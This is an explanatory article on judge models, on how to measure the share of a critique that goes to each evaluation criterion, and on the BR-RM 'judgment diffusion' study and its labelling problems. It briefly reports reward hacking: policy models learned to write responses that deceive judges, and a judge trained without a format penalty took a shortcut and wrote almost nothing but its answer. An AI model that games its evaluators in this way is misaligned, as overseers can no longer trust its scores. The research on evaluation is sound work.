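# Measuring which evaluation criteria a judge model's critiques address

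## Judge models, critiques and what "attention" means

A judge model is a language model that evaluates what other language models write. It receives a request and one or more responses, and returns a verdict, which is either a score for each response or a choice between them. Developers use judge models where no simple program can check the answer. A program can check the result of a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but a person or a model has to read medical advice to tell whether it is good. People used to do most of this reading, but judge models now do a large part of it.

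Many judges write a critique as well as a verdict. The critique is the text where the judge discusses the responses, including any reasoning it writes out. To find out which qualities a judge writes about, researchers label each sentence of its critiques with the quality it addresses, compute each quality's share of the text, and average the shares over many cases.

A criterion is a single quality of this kind, such as factual accuracy or clarity, and a rubric is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a rubric as a set of criteria attached to a particular request. A developer may write the rubric in advance, or the judge may write its own after seeing the request.

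### From a bare number to a written evaluation

A reward model produces verdicts that are used to train another model. The older kind, a scalar reward model, outputs only a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes it as usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one score. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the preferred response gets the higher score. A generative reward model writes its evaluation in words, and a program extracts the score or choice from the text. Some hybrids produce a critique and a separate number.

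*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows the difference between scalar and generative models. A student had asked for an exam review in behavioural neuroscience, with analogies or metaphors. The scalar model scored the two responses 0.4665 and 0.3209, the opposite order to the reference label, and its output contains no text to measure. The generative model first wrote four criteria with percentages beside them: 30% each for depth of analogies and coverage, and 20% each for clarity and engagement. It then discussed both responses and scored them 8 and 9, which matched the label.

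The verdicts matter most when they are used to train another model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several responses to the same request and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Over thousands of requests, this pushes the model towards whatever raises the judge's scores. If factual errors barely lower those scores, training does little to discourage them, no matter how often the critiques mention them.

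Large developers now use judge models in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes how the company replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model and rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify. The model being trained also acts as the judge.

A judge's score on a test set is a poor guide to how well it will work for training other models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to agree with a stronger one, then used the small judges to train other models. The judges that reasoned before scoring and those that didn't agreed with the stronger judge at fairly close rates, but they produced very different models. As training went on, models trained with the non-reasoning judges scored higher with those judges but lower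 with the stronger one. The stronger judge rated the models trained with reasoning judges highly, partly because those models had learned to write responses that deceive judges.

### Three quantities in one critique

An invented case helps to separate three things that are easy to run together. A user asks how long cooked chicken keeps in the refrigerator. The standard advice is three to four days. Answer A gives that figure in one plain paragraph. Answer B gives ten days, under neat headings, and adds tips on freezing and reheating. The judge writes:

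> Answer A is one plain paragraph and easy to follow. Answer B sorts its advice under short headings, which makes it quicker to scan. Answer B also covers freezing and reheating, which Answer A leaves out. Both answers are friendly in tone. Answer B's figure of ten days is wrong.
>
> Verdict: Answer A.

The critique has 50 words without the verdict line, and they divide as follows.

| Criterion | Words | Share of the text | Answer it favours |
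|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 24 | 48% | B, on balance |
| Completeness | 12 | 24% | B |
| Factual accuracy | 8 | 16% | A |
| Tone | 6 | 12% | neither |

Mention is the crudest of the three quantities because it records only whether a criterion comes up. All four criteria come up here, so by this measure tone and accuracy count equally.

The third column shows the allocation, which is the share of one critique's text that goes to each criterion. Clarity has the largest share by a wide margin, and accuracy has the third largest.

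The weight of a criterion is how much a difference on that criterion changes the verdict, whatever the critique says. The table doesn't show it. Accuracy seems to have had the greatest weight, since it is the only criterion that favours Answer A and Answer A won. Correcting "ten days" to "four days" in Answer B and running the judge again would test this. If the critique is a fair guide, the judge should then pick B, because every remaining difference favours B. If it still picks A, something else affected the verdict, perhaps a preference for the shorter answer or the one it reads first. The critique doesn't mention length or position, so their allocation is zero, but either could have a large weight.

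A critique can also discuss a criterion that the judge gives no weight. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the request asks for them, so the judge may mention formatting only to dismiss it. The paper also warns that a judge can reach the correct preference for the wrong reason and make a shallow difference look like a legitimate criterion.

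Percentages that a judge model generates itself, like those in the neuroscience case, are part of its text output. The model does not have to compute its scores from them, so they are not weights in this sense either.

Papers on judge models often use "attention" to mean how a judge's critique is divided among criteria. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Think Twice*, where they propose that judges suffer from judgment diffusion, a habit of covering many criteria and examining none in depth. Their two-pass "branch-and-rethink" judge is designed to correct this. They counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes, so "attention" here means a share of written text. It does not mean a transformer's attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much the computation at one position in a text draws on the other positions.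 A reader can work out the shares from the critique alone, without the access to the network's internals that attention weights require.

### What the judging protocol settles in advance

An allocation also depends on how the developer set up the judging, mainly on whether the critique comes before or after the verdict and whether the judge handles all criteria in one call or each in a separate call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for open-ended tasks, in which each call covers one criterion and the judge writes a critique before giving a true-or-false verdict.

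Order matters because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the text before it. A critique that comes first is part of what the model works from when it reaches the verdict. It can influence the verdict, though nothing guarantees that it does. A critique that comes second cannot have influenced a verdict already on the page. Its allocation describes a justification. (If the judge reasons at length before the verdict and then adds a short explanation, the reasoning belongs to the critique too, and a researcher who measures only the explanation has measured the wrong part.)

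There is some evidence that writing the critique first affects the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, told judges to give their decision with no explanation, and the consistency of the verdicts fell widely, on both easy and hard cases. Writing the critique first does not always help, however. Zhang and colleagues compared the two orders by training small models on the verdicts, and the verdict-first order gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can make a weak judge's verdict inaccurate too. They also had another model check whether each critique supported its verdict, and verdict-first critiques did so more often in seven of eight settings. A critique written to defend an existing decision would be expected to support it, so this agreement is weak evidence that the critique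 gives the judge's reasons.

With verdict-first protocols, some pipelines save computation by reading only the first token of the judge's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges sometimes open with one answer and then reason their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. In those cases, the pipeline records the first answer, but the critique supports the second.

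The number of calls restricts the measurement more severely. With one call per criterion, the rubric's designer has largely fixed how much text each topic receives. If a rubric has six items about accuracy and one about clarity, and the explanations are of similar length, accuracy receives about 86% of the text because of how the rubric was written, not because the judge chose to neglect clarity. The judge's own emphasis can be measured only in smaller differences, such as whether explanations run longer for some items or whether the judge discusses clarity when asked about accuracy.

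In the same arrangement the designer often sets part of the weight as well. Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula for turning the separate verdicts into one reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the importance that the rubric assigns to it, with negative values for faults. Suppose a rubric has two desirable items worth 5 and 3 and one fault worth −2, so the denominator is 8. A response that satisfies both desirable items and avoids the fault earns 1, and one that misses only the first item earns 3/8. The formula determines how much each verdict changes the reward, but not whether the judge detects a real difference between responses. If the judge marks every response as accurate, differences in accuracy have no effect on the reward, even at $w = 5$.

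Developers have reasons to judge each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) separates criteria to avoid halo effects, in which an impression of one quality affects the rating of another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how much judging criteria together changes the verdicts. The researchers gave judge models the same medical conversations and criteria, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in one call. For Qwen3-32B, the two methods agreed on about 89% of individual criteria, but the complete set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation does not explain the gap, because every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a run. Changing only the order of the criteria could also flip a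 verdict.

A judge's rating can depend on the questions asked before it in the same prompt. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a judge rated explanations on several questions in one prompt, ending with overall quality. When the judge rated overall quality in a separate call, the rating's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89. AUROC measures how well scores separate good cases from bad ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

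The allocation from a joint call therefore depends on the judge, the list of criteria and their order. It also depends on the output format. The joint prompt that Zhang and colleagues used requires a separate explanation for every numbered item, which largely determines the allocation, as separate calls do. The measurement is most informative when the judge evaluates a whole case in one critique and chooses what to discuss.

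### Uses of the measurement

This measurement can help find neglected criteria. A developer who wants a judge for medical answers can run it on a few hundred cases and see whether a tenth of the critique text addresses potential harm or almost none does. A low share is only a reason to look closer. Some criteria deserve little text because responses rarely differ on them, and others can be settled in a few words, like the eight about the chicken.

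Averaged allocations are also useful for comparing judges. Standard benchmarks count how often a judge picks the response that people preferred, so two judges can get the same score even if one writes mostly about reasoning errors and the other mostly about presentation. Averaged allocations show that difference, provided both judges evaluated the same cases under the same protocol.

The measurement can also be used to check a judge before it is used in training. Correct verdicts alone are weak evidence that a judge evaluates well. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with rewards only for the right final choice. Its accuracy on final choices rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. When they also supervised the criterion judgments, the figures reached 76.68% and 65.75%, and models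 trained with the resulting judge won more comparisons on two public benchmarks. An allocation would not have caught the fall in criterion accuracy by itself, since it records what a sentence is about and not whether the sentence is right. It can, however, show that a judge has stopped discussing a criterion altogether before a training run begins.

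## How one study measured what two reward models wrote about

*Think Twice*, the paper that introduced judgment diffusion, also contains a small example of this kind of measurement. Jiao and colleagues posted it in October 2025 and last revised it in January 2026. In an appendix, they compare the critiques of two judges, one of them their own, and conclude that the other judge scatters its text over many criteria while theirs concentrates on the few that matter. The study goes through the whole procedure, from choosing cases to averaging the shares, and runs into most of the problems that arise in any such measurement.

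### Judgment diffusion and the branch-and-rethink judge

Jiao and colleagues hypothesize that having to grade a response as a whole causes focus dilution, which in turn leads to shallow analysis. They think the problem affects every kind of reward model, including scalar ones. Most generative models write an explanation first but still follow a fixed rubric to reach a single overall decision. Even judges trained to reason at length tend to reason about the whole rubric, and nothing makes them return to a problem they have found.

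As evidence, they cite earlier benchmark studies in which judges missed small factual mistakes and local errors in reasoning, and let style influence their decisions. Diffusion would explain those failures, but so would a lack of knowledge, since a judge that doesn't know when a treaty was signed will miss a wrong date however much it writes about accuracy. Measuring which criteria the critiques address is a more direct test, at least of focus dilution.

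Their remedy is BR-RM (branch-and-rethink reward model), which evaluates a pair of responses in two turns. In the first turn, the prompt tells the judge to choose one to three criteria (called "abilities" in the prompt) from a list of eight: information accuracy, computational precision, logical reasoning, implementation capability (roughly, whether code works), safety awareness, response completeness, instruction adherence and communication clarity. The judge then lists specific errors in each response under the criteria it chose, or writes that it found none.

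In the second turn, the judge receives the conversation, both responses and its own notes. The prompt now adds an order of priority for each kind of task. For factual, computational and technical requests, correctness comes first, then process, then presentation. For creative requests, the user's intent comes first, then the quality of the content, then creativity. The judge discusses each response again in light of these priorities and picks one of the two responses.

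Jiao and colleagues trained two versions with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward for each critique was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 10\,R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the output has the required structure and −100 if it doesn't. $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 0 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, and it counts only when the structure is valid. A correct verdict therefore earns 0, a wrong one −10 and a malformed output −100. The formula has no term for how the judge divides its text among criteria. It does protect the two-turn structure, though. When the researchers removed the format penalty, the judge found a shortcut and wrote little besides its final answer.

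### From single sentences to an average

For comparison, they used RRM-32B, a judge with 32 billion parameters. In *Reward Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained it to reason at length before choosing between two responses. Its training reward was even simpler, +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Its free-form reasoning makes up almost the whole critique. Guo and colleagues found that the text after the reasoning was under 100 tokens in every output they measured.

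The measurement itself had five steps.

1. The researchers took cases from RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist superficial cues such as length. It has splits for chat, code, mathematics and safety. They took 100 cases per split and looked for ones where particular criteria mattered, such as code cases that hinge on a subtle bug or safety cases with a potential for harm.
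2. Both judges evaluated the cases with the same limit of 16,384 tokens.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the labeller. It read each critique and assigned every sentence to one criterion from a predefined list. For BR-RM, the text of both turns counted.
4. For each case, the researchers computed the percentage of tokens that went to each criterion.
5. They averaged these percentages over the cases in each split.

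The sampling is partly unclear because the appendix describes 100 chat cases twice, once as cases that need factual accuracy and sound reasoning, and once as general conversations that need factuality and completeness. The chart covers four splits, so it can include only one chat sample.

On the chat cases, over 70% of BR-RM's text was about information accuracy or logical reasoning. On the code cases, over 75% was about implementation capability or computational precision. RRM-32B's text was spread more widely on both, including over clarity of writing and relevance of content, and only about 25% of its code critiques was about implementation capability. Jiao and colleagues consider clarity and relevance minor in these cases because current models already write well. They interpret the results as support for both halves of the hypothesis.

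The code comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts two criteria for BR-RM but only one for RRM-32B. A fair comparison would use the same two criteria for both judges. If another 20% of RRM-32B's text were about computational precision, for example, the comparison would be 75% against 45% instead of 75% against 25%, which is still a large gap. A figure for one criterion also depends more on how the labeller separates the criteria. A sentence like "the loop computes one term too few" could be labelled as implementation or computation, and that choice would change RRM-32B's 25% but not BR-RM's combined 75%.

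Chance is a smaller worry. The appendix gives no margins of error, but we can bound them. A share lies between 0% and 100%, so its standard deviation can't be much more than 50 percentage points, and the standard error of an average over 100 cases can't be much more than 5. A difference of 30 points or more would be well outside that. However, the bound only covers variation among cases like the ones the researchers picked. They chose chat cases that required accuracy and reasoning, then reported that their judge wrote mostly about accuracy and reasoning. That is a reasonable way to check that a judge addresses the criteria that matter in a case, but it can't show how either judge divides its text on RM-Bench as a whole, or whether BR-RM would write about clarity in a case where clarity was the real difference.

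The shares are much weaker evidence of shallow analysis. Jiao and colleagues argue that the common token limit lets them see how each judge divides a fixed number of tokens, but the judges may have used very different amounts of that limit. If RRM-32B wrote 2,000 tokens about a piece of code and gave implementation 25%, it would have written 500 tokens on whether the code works. If BR-RM wrote 600 tokens and gave implementation 75%, it would have written 450. RRM-32B would then have written more about implementation despite its lower share. These lengths are invented, since the appendix discusses only shares. Even the number of tokens is a poor measure of depth, because a judge can write 500 tokens about a function without finding the bug in it.

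If each critique concentrates on a different criterion, the average can also look spread out. The 25% figure alone does not rule this out for RRM-32B.

### What the prompts had already decided

BR-RM's prompt instructs it to choose at most three criteria and report problems under those, which by itself produces some concentration. A judge that divides its text evenly among three criteria will give any two of them 67% of the text, and one that chooses only two will give them all of it. So a judge would produce combined shares of roughly over 70% and over 75% if it followed the instruction, usually chose the expected criteria, and divided its text among them without regard to which mattered most.

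In a separate analysis in the paper, BR-RM chose an average of 2.5 criteria per case across RM-Bench, which Jiao and colleagues describe as sparse. But the maximum was three, so the judge must have chosen all three in at least half of the cases. It is unknown how many it would choose with no maximum.

The prompt doesn't determine which criteria the judge chooses, so here the same analysis is better evidence of adaptation. BR-RM selected safety awareness in 91% of the safety cases and implementation capability in 94% of the code cases. A judge that applied one rubric to everything wouldn't show that pattern. But this is an easy test, since the judge only has to recognise a request for code. The prompt also makes the test easier by marking functional errors, harmful content and wrong conclusions as "CRITICAL". And the percentages record how often the judge selected a criterion, which is closer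 to a mention than to an allocation.

BR-RM's prompt lists communication clarity as one of eight abilities, but it describes the errors to look for only under the other seven. The second turn then puts presentation last for technical tasks. If BR-RM writes little about clarity, that may be because its designers had already decided that clarity rarely matters.

The baseline, RRM-32B, may have been prompted to consider many criteria. The prompt that Guo and colleagues recommend for it instructs the model to check first whether a response carries out the instruction, and then to assess its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It also instructs the model not to favour a response for its length or position. A judge that follows this prompt will cover several criteria because the prompt lists them. Jiao and colleagues do not say which prompt they gave RRM-32B. If it was this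 one, the study compared a judge told to choose a few criteria with a judge told to consider many, and the difference in allocation partly reflects those instructions. Repeating the measurement with RRM-32B instructed to choose one to three criteria would show how much of the difference is due to the prompts.

The two judges also format their critiques differently, which affects the labelling. BR-RM names its chosen criteria at the start and organises its notes around them, so a labeller can often follow the headings. RRM-32B writes out its reasoning as it goes. The page where Guo and colleagues publish the model includes a sample critique of two answers to "How do I detail a car?" Of the 19 sentences before the final choice, three only restate the task and at least five list what one of the answers contains, such as the steps for cleaning the interior. A sentence near the end, "It doesn't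 add unnecessary information but covers all necessary steps", addresses both relevance and completeness. The closing judgement describes the winner as more precise, more helpful and more detailed.

A labeller that must put every sentence under exactly one criterion has to choose one even for the restated task and the list of cleaning steps. It might put the first under instruction adherence or relevance and the second under completeness, but those labels wouldn't show that the judge was weighing those qualities. RRM-32B also writes many sentences about its own reasoning. Guo and colleagues searched its output for words that signal self-checking, such as "wait" and "make sure", and found them in about 63% of critiques. A sentence like "Wait, perhaps I'm missing something" fits none of the criteria. If GPT-4o distributed such sentences over several criteria, RRM-32B's critiques would look more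 evenly spread across criteria than they are. If it gave them the same label as the sentences around them, the effect could be small. The appendix reports no check of GPT-4o's labels against human labels, so we can't tell which happened, or whether GPT-4o was equally reliable on both kinds of text.

The list of criteria may also fit BR-RM's vocabulary better than RRM-32B's, which can make BR-RM look more focused. All four criteria that BR-RM concentrates on appear word for word in its own prompt. "Writing Clarity" and "Content Relevance", which Jiao and colleagues give as examples of criteria that RRM-32B's text addressed, do not appear in RRM-32B's prompt, although it has a near equivalent for clarity.

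Besides prompts and labelling, the judges differ in base model, training data and size, and it is unclear from the appendix whether the 8-billion- or 14-billion-parameter version of BR-RM was measured. The study shows fairly convincingly that BR-RM's critiques are more concentrated than RRM-32B's, but the size of the gap is uncertain and the study doesn't isolate the reason for it.

### Whether the focused judge is more accurate because it is focused

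The practical claim behind judgment diffusion is that focus improves verdicts. BR-RM is the more accurate judge overall, with its 14-billion-parameter version averaging 84.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 81.7 for RRM-32B. To find the source of this accuracy, Jiao and colleagues removed parts of BR-RM's design and tested what was left.

| Version of BR-RM | Average, 8B | Average, 14B |
|---|---|---|
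| Full model, two turns | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both turns merged into one instruction | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two turns, but no choice of criteria in the first | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |

Merging the two turns lowers the larger model's score by 0.9 points. It still beats RRM-32B by 1.6 points, so most of its 2.5-point lead does not depend on having a separate second turn. However, the merged version still chooses its criteria and may be just as focused as the full model, so this comparison tests the effect of the two turns more than the effect of focus.

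The closest thing to a test of focus is the version without a choice of criteria, which also takes two turns but uses the second for a generic request to evaluate again. Its average is 82.5, a loss of 1.7 points, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to judgment diffusion in the second turn. This is the best evidence in the paper that choosing criteria helps. But removing the choice of criteria also removed the notes the judge would have written about specific errors under those criteria. A second evaluation with a list of suspected errors could be more accurate than one without, even if both spread their text across criteria in the same way.

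Measuring the allocation of the version without a choice of criteria would have helped to separate these explanations. If that version had spread its text more widely than the full model, diffusion would be a plausible cause of its lower score, but if its allocation had been about the same, the missing notes would be the better explanation. The paper measures allocation only for the full BR-RM and for RRM-32B, so it never connects a change in focus to a change in accuracy. The cases in the appendix, which each have a critique and a verdict, could have provided another test. Comparing a single judge's accuracy on its most concentrated and most diffuse critiques would at least have held the model and the prompt constant.

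The result for the first turn alone fits the hypothesis poorly. Of the four versions, this one ties the critique most closely to the chosen criteria, yet it has the lowest score at both sizes. Jiao and colleagues explain that without a second turn the judge puts too much emphasis on small flaws and lacks a "comprehensive perspective". They may well be right, but that would mean a judge sometimes needs a broader view. They also trained versions with three and four turns, but accuracy was highest with two. They suspect that judges that keep rechecking begin to find errors that aren't there.

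Results on the separate splits of RM-Bench are similarly mixed. The 14-billion-parameter BR-RM beats RRM-32B on code (79.8% to 75.0%) and chat (77.3% to 73.7%), and leads slightly in mathematics. It loses on safety, 93.7% to 95.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter version scores lower still, at 92.7%, even though safety is one of the areas where BR-RM's choice of criteria was most consistent. Differences in training data could explain the safety results, since only one of BR-RM's four training datasets covers safety. They could also explain some of its lead on code, since one of the datasets consists entirely of programming examples.

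The paper's case study shows that the way a critique is allocated across criteria can differ widely from the reasons for its verdict. A user asks for a C++ function that returns, in increasing order, the numbers in a list that have no even digits. BR-RM selects implementation capability, computational precision and instruction adherence as criteria, evaluates both responses on each, and finds no critical error in either. In the second turn, it prefers the first response because that response includes a ready-to-run example program, which the second response has commented out. Jiao and colleagues attribute the ranking to differences in presentation and completeness, neither of which BR-RM had selected as a criterion. A labeller would probably assign most of this critique to the three selected criteria, on which the responses were tied, and only a small share to the difference that decided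 the ranking.

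## Choosing the criteria, dividing the critique and labelling each part

Before computing any shares, a researcher has to decide which criteria to look for, how to divide the critique, and what instructions to give the labeller. In the BR-RM study, Jiao and colleagues used a predefined list of criteria and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to one of them. Other choices can give quite different shares for the same critique.

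### Where the list of criteria comes from

A researcher can take the list from the judge's own rubric, fix one in advance, or build one from the critiques.

The judge's own rubric is the natural choice to check whether a judge covers what its developer told it to cover. It works badly for comparing judges with different vocabularies, and for judges that write a new rubric for every case. For example, a criterion like "depth of analogies", written for a neuroscience review, is meaningless for a sorting function. Someone has to translate such criteria into a common list before the shares can be averaged.

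A list fixed in advance gives every judge the same categories. It also prevents the researcher from reading the critiques and then choosing categories that make a favoured judge look good. But the list may not fit what the judges write. If a judge often discusses whether an answer suits a child and the list has no category for that, the labeller will put those sentences under clarity, tone or another category that doesn't fit.

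To build a list of criteria from the critiques, a researcher reads a sample, notes what each sentence evaluates, and groups the notes until further critiques add no new groups. The sample should contain an equal number of critiques from each judge in the comparison, or the list will fit some judges better than others. It should not include any critiques used in the final measurement.

How widely a judge's text appears to be spread also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. Four of the eight abilities in BR-RM's prompt are about whether a response is correct (information accuracy, computational precision, logical reasoning and implementation capability), and only communication clarity is mainly about presentation. If we labelled critiques with that list, a judge that wrote only about correctness could have its text divided among four categories, while one that wrote only about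 style would have all its text in one. Anyone who claims that a judge spreads its text widely should therefore repeat the calculation with related categories merged.

Categories can also overlap. BR-RM's prompt puts "requirement misses" under instruction adherence and "missing content" under response completeness, so both cover a complaint that an answer gives two examples when the user asked for three. It also puts "step validity" under computational precision and "logical flaws" under logical reasoning, though an invalid step in a calculation is arguably a logical flaw. Such overlap is common. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), which audits a scheme for classifying failures in multilingual mathematical reasoning, cites a survey that found overlapping criteria and inconsistent practice across studies. The audit's own results agree with these findings.

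If the labeller consistently prefers one of two overlapping categories, the other can end up with almost no labels. Overlap distorts a comparison between judges most when the label depends on wording. Suppose one judge writes that an answer "doesn't follow the request for three examples" and another writes that it "is missing an example". The complaint is the same, but the first goes under instruction adherence and the second under completeness, so the judges appear to address different criteria. The researcher can merge the two categories or write a rule for the boundary, such as counting an omission as instruction adherence if the user asked for the item and as completeness otherwise.

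### Text that belongs to no criterion

Judges also restate the task, solve the problem themselves, comment on their own reasoning and give a verdict. If there is no "other" category, this text gets counted under the evaluation criteria and inflates their shares, as may have happened with RRM-32B.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 30% of a critique is text of this kind, and the rest is 80% about accuracy and 20% about clarity. If the labeller spreads the 30% evenly over a list of eight criteria, accuracy gets about 60% instead of 80%, clarity gets 18% instead of 20%, and the six criteria the judge never discussed get almost 4% each.

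A single "other" category removes that distortion, but separate labels for restatement, working, self-comment and verdict are more useful because these kinds of text need different treatment. Restatements and bare verdicts like "Answer A is better" can usually be left out of the calculation. But in "Answer A is better because its dates are right", the second half is about accuracy and should count.

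The judge's own working is hard to label. A judge that compares two answers to a mathematics problem may solve the problem first, and its solution can take up most of the critique. The solution evaluates neither answer, but the judge may need it to check them. Leaving the solution out understates how much of the critique serves accuracy, and counting it as accuracy makes that share depend heavily on the solution's length. If working has its own label, the researcher can compute the shares both ways and report both.

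Headings and linking phrases raise the same question on a smaller scale. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mark the words in medical and scientific answers that were relevant to a given criterion. They counted a heading or transition as relevant if it introduced relevant content. Applied to critiques, that rule would count slightly more text as relevant for judges that organise their notes under headings.

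### How large a unit to label

The crudest approach is to search for keywords without dividing the critique into units. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does this to support its finding that citations and other signs of authority influence judges, even apart from the length they add. When a response with citations won, the judges' explanations consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify. But explanations of ties could mention the citations too, so the paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it and treats the keyword counts only as supporting evidence. Keyword searches also miss criticism that doesn't use the expected words, such as "I have no way to check any of this".

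Sentences are the simplest unit that covers the whole critique. A program can find most of them without a model, and every word belongs to exactly one. But a sentence can evaluate several things, or none.

An atomic claim is a single evaluative statement, so "Answer A is correct but hard to follow" contains two. A whole point is larger than a claim and includes its evidence. For example, a judge might write, "The loop starts at 1. The list starts at 0. The function therefore skips the first item." These three sentences make one point. The first two only state facts about the code, so a labeller that sees them without the third might label them as restatement.

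Points are closest to how people give reasons, but labellers can easily disagree about where a point ends. Claims are easier to separate, and studies that check critiques' content in detail have usually used them.

### Atomic units in *The Critique of Critique*

An early example is *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which divides critiques into "atomic information units", defined as the smallest units that can convey a piece of information by themselves. Its authors wanted to score critiques, and they reasoned that units can be counted, while an amount of information can't be measured directly.

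GPT-4 extracted the units, using a prompt with four worked examples. One example uses a four-sentence critique of an answer about sweetening bread. The critique opens with a general sentence, continues with "Flour is not sweet. Dusting it onto the bread would not sweeten the bread," and ends by recommending powdered sugar. The extraction also produces four units, but they don't match the sentences one to one. It merges the first two sentences, leaves the third as its own unit, and splits the last into "The correct answer is to dust powdered sugar" and "Sugar is sweet".

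"Sugar is sweet" is a good unit for fact-checking, which this method was made for. But it doesn't evaluate anything, so a researcher who uses the method to measure criteria would need to label it as working or drop it.

Sun and colleagues then computed precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of a critique's units that are true. Recall is the proportion of units in a reference critique, written by GPT-4, that the critique also contains or implies. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum.

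In one of their cases, counting units hid the one mistake that mattered. The question was which of two men was in bed with an injury, given that Kevin was more physically versatile than Nick. A model wrongly answered Kevin, and another model's critique called that answer correct. The critique's precision was still 71%, because five of its seven units were true, including that Nick was confined to bed, and the wrong verdict counted no more than any other unit.

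The method worked fairly well. Across human-written and model-written critiques, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 85% to 89% of units, about as often as another person did. F1 scores computed from its labels had a correlation with those computed from human labels of 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique an overall score, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. But the human labellers worked with units and reference critiques that GPT-4 had produced, so these correlations don't test the extraction. Sun and colleagues relied on two students to rate the extraction, and they gave it about 6.7 out of 7.

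The number of units also affects how coarse the shares are. Human-written critiques had 3.3 units on average and model-written ones had 8.1. If every unit counts equally, changing one label in a three-unit critique can move a criterion's share by 33 percentage points. Weighting each unit by its number of words makes the shares less coarse, but a long unit can then dominate them.

### Claims and matching in EnGRICH

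*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Tencent about training judges with human critiques, gives a more careful set of extraction rules. It addresses the problem that a judge choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces bad critiques.

Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs of responses, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. From those 12,000, a helper model called MetaCritic learned what a good critique should mention. For each pair it writes one to five key points, such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong", and then compares the judge's critique with each of them. A point counts as a match if the critique makes it fully and correctly. It counts as missing if the critique omits it or covers only part, and as incorrect if the critique contradicts it. For $m$ matches,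 $u$ missing points and $e$ incorrect ones, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A correct verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a malformed output earns −1. For a critique with two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, $q$ is 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique had left out the point it got wrong, $q$ would have been 0.67. Unlike BR-RM's reward, this one gives the judge credit for relevant content, but only when the verdict is right.

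To test the trained judges, Li and colleagues compared their critiques with human ones, using claims that GPT-5.5 extracted from each critique separately. The model had to preserve which response each claim was about, whether the claim was praise or criticism, and how specific it was. It had to split independent claims but keep a comparison whole if it expressed one criterion, as in "A is clearer than B". It also had to keep vague praise, unsupported assertions and every repetition, without correcting mistakes or aiming for a particular number of claims. It could leave out only bare verdicts, formatting and introductions that evaluate nothing.

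These rules are better for measuring shares than those in *The Critique of Critique*. Vague praise and repetition take up space in a critique, so a labeller that removed them would make a rambling judge look focused.

GPT-5.5 also turned each human critique into a checklist of three to seven items. It then scored every combination of claim and checklist item at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how well they matched. A program chose the best one-to-one pairing, in which each claim and each item can be used only once. If $M$ is the total score of that pairing, $a$ the number of claims and $h$ the number of items, then

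$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the one-to-one rule in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* so that a judge couldn't earn credit for several human reasons with one broad statement. Suppose a critique has six claims and the checklist has four items. The claim "B follows the instructions better" half-matches two items, a length limit and a required product name, and another claim fully matches a third item. Under the rule, $M$ is 1.5 and $F_1$ is 0.30. If the broad claim could count twice, $F_1$ would be 0.40.

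Wang and colleagues also give an example of a difference that criterion labels can't capture. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred Response B, partly because it labelled its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" and Response A didn't mention length. The larger model o3 also preferred B, but noted that A broke the limit. A labeller would put both comments under instruction adherence, but only o3's addressed whether the advertisements met the limit. When scored against a human expert's four reasons, o3-mini's critique got 0% and o3's got 75%.

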